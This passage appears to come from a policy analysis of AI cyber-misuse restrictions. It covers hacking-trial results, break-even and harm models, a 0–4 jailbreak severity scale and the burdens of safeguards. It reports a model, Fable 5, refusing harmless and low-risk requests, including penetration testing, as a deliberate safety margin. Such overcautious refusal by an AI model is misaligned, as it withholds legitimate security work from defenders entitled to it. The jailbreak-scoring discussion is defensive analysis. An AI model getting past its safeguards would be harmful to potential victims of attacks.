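The results, which RAND published on 28 May 2026, also went out of date quickly. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The follow-up did not test novices, but a novice who can install Claude Code would need to add very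 little.

Experienced people can also gain a lot from AI. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 penetration testers of similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, and experts scored the flaws that the testers proved.

| | With AI | Without AI |
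|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Testers who found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Out-of-bounds actions in total | 505 | 8 |

The results affect both sides of the break-even calculation. Authorised testers who use AI find more flaws that owners can fix, which raises B. Criminals with the same skills would presumably gain too, which raises A. The out-of-bounds actions reduce the defensive benefit, because testers who stray into another company's system cause harm themselves. Four of the testers took 87 per cent of those actions, so supervising a few people more closely might have prevented most of them.

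The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but never got into the internal network. A tester without AI got the highest individual score, 158. An average gain is therefore weak evidence of what AI adds for the best attackers.

Neither trial measured s directly. Both compared people who had AI with people who had none, whereas an attacker who loses access to one model can usually get another. Yu and colleagues found their large effect with a cheap open model that would remain available even if a government restricted every American frontier model. A trial designed to inform this decision would give one group the restricted model and the other group the best unrestricted model, both with a good scaffold.

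### Modelling an attack step by step

Trials cannot show how many gangs would use a model or how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate this by multiplying four quantities:

**yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

One can estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into ATT&CK tactics and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Because the chances are multiplied, small improvements at each step compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 60 per cent brings the total to almost 8 per cent.

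Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The yearly harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 30 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the harm nearly triples to $57.6 million, although none of those three figures doubles.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They linked each quantity to AI models' scores on two public hacking tests and ran thousands of random simulations to show the range of possible losses. In seven of the nine, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm, with the largest increase in amateur phishing.

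Expected harm fell in two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers. The estimates for most scenarios came from simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as people with different careers. Expected harm fell partly because these simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

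### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues also asked human experts for estimates about ransomware attacks on small companies. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 people they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.

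The experts varied widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its starting level, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold.

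An error of that size in A could reverse the result of the break-even calculation. If the true harm were $10 million a month instead of $100 million, the suspension could never prevent enough harm to justify the $32 million it costs defenders. If it were $1 billion, the suspension would be worthwhile for any s below about 0.97. Officials should therefore publish a range for each quantity and say which one would change their decision. If that quantity is s, testing rival models is a better use of money than asking experts to guess total harm again.

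### What insurers could add

Cybersecurity risks are hard to model because data are scarce and conditions change quickly, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Analysts therefore often start from known software flaws, but the standard severity score for these flaws largely ignores how likely attackers are to exploit them in a particular setting.

Insurance claims could help estimate the damage per successful attack, one of the hardest quantities to find in public sources. Insurers know how many customers they cover, how many made a claim and what each attack cost. No published study appears to use claims to measure AI's contribution. Claims also exclude failed attacks, uninsured victims and losses below the deductible, and insurers often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

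Comparing insurance claims before and during a suspension like the one in June 2026 would not reliably reveal a small fall in attacks. If insurers normally received 300 claims a month, they would expect about 190 in 19 days, and chance alone would move that figure by about 14 in either direction. A 5 per cent fall in attacks would mean only about 10 fewer claims, too few to distinguish from chance. Insurers could learn more by recording the attack method in every claim and sharing the totals over several years.

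### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Officials sometimes have to judge a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, within days. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July that is meant to help. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026).

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | A jailbreak scores higher if |
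|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find it more easily |

The scores combine into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a severe flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick fix.

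If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. The reason is the same as in the break-even formula, where s equals 1 if public tools do the job as well, so blocking the jailbreak prevents no harm. Fixing it could still block honest requests, because that requires a stricter classifier.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to show how a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is identical in both cases, so a score needs a date and a list of the tools reviewers compared it with.

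If officials and Anthropic had both accepted this scale before the June suspension, they could have tested whether public models found the same flaws without a jailbreak. The scale measures only the danger, so officials would also have needed an estimate of what defenders would lose to decide whether to suspend the model. Because reviewers can only raise a score, their mistakes will tend towards too much restriction.

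The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since taken up the same idea. It proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would be more useful to governments than separate scales for each developer, provided someone outside the industry can check the scores.

### Burdens that are easy to miss

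Lost defensive work is hard to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is a useful start, but the index counts requests without weighing their value. Refusing one hospital's question during an attack can do more harm than refusing a thousand students' questions. In the RAND trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

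Safeguards often include monitoring, which can intrude on users' privacy. Attackers are rare, so most of the people flagged may be innocent. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100 million users are attackers. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Staff might then read a journalist's notes or a lawyer's questions about a client. Identity checks also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

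Developers can reduce these burdens by having staff read only the flagged passages, deleting the rest on a fixed date and requiring a court order before handing records to the police. They should also give users whose accounts they close a reason and a chance to appeal.

Anthropic wrote in July that it expected Fable 5 to block penetration testing and bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Fable 5 also blocked many requests that Anthropic considered low-risk or even harmless, as a deliberate "safety margin" wider than for earlier models. The margin catches more attacks, but it also blocks people who were doing nothing wrong. Vetted access has since restored some of this security research.

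Researchers who test the safeguards themselves have a separate problem with reporting what they find. Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Even well-connected testers find that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has both direct experience of the problem and an interest in better terms. A researcher who risks losing an account may stop looking for weaknesses, and attackers will then find them first.

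**Competition and concentrated power.** Restrictions give approved organisations a better tool than their rivals have. This advantage should fade on fixed tasks, where cheap models eventually catch up. But companies that always benefit from models that handle longer tasks or make fewer errors will keep paying for the strongest ones, so frontier ability may stay with a few wealthy organisations, as Fogelson and colleagues warn.

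Restricting access to an AI model prevents the most harm when attackers have no good substitute. Competitors, critics and smaller countries then have none either, so the case for outside oversight is strongest when a restriction is most effective. Governments also use these models for their own cyber operations, so the officials who decide who gets access may be deciding who can match their government's capabilities.

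Some of these burdens should not be measured in money. A court could strike down a measure that allowed everyone's private messages to be read, even if it prevented more losses than it caused. Officials can put a price on delayed repairs, but they should treat basic privacy and the right to a fair hearing as limits on what a measure may do.

### Acting before the proof arrives

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

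Supporters of early action can point to the RAND studies. A government that had waited for the trial's results would have learned in May that AI gave attackers little measurable help, but by then publicly available agents could already solve every challenge. Supporters of waiting can answer that forecasts have often predicted more harm than observed attacks have shown, and that a restriction hinders defenders from the first day. They can add that agencies and companies get used to a rule and defend it after it has stopped serving its purpose.

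A temporary restriction can partly address both concerns. Suppose officials do not know whether misuse would cause $250 million or $50 million of harm a month, and they see a one-in-four chance that the higher figure is correct. With the other numbers from the break-even example, a suspension gains $68 million a month if the higher figure is correct and loses $12 million a month if the lower one is. Its expected gain is $8 million a month.

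| Policy | Average gain per month, months 1–3 | Average gain per month, from month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend and never review | $8 million | $8 million |
| Wait for a three-month study, then decide | 0 | $17 million |
| Suspend during the study, then decide | $8 million | $17 million |

Suspending the model during the study does best, because officials keep the restriction afterwards only if the danger turns out to be high. The example assumes that the study gives a clear answer and that s does not change. If the chance of the higher figure were one in ten, the suspension would lose an average of $4 million a month during the study, and waiting would be better.

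Proportionality also depends on which mistakes officials could undo. They can lift a suspension, although defenders cannot recover the lost weeks, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A developer that delays publishing the weights for three months can still publish them later, so officials can justify a short delay to an open release with weaker evidence than they would need to suspend a model that hospitals already use. The delay still needs an end date, and the government should start collecting the missing evidence on the first day.
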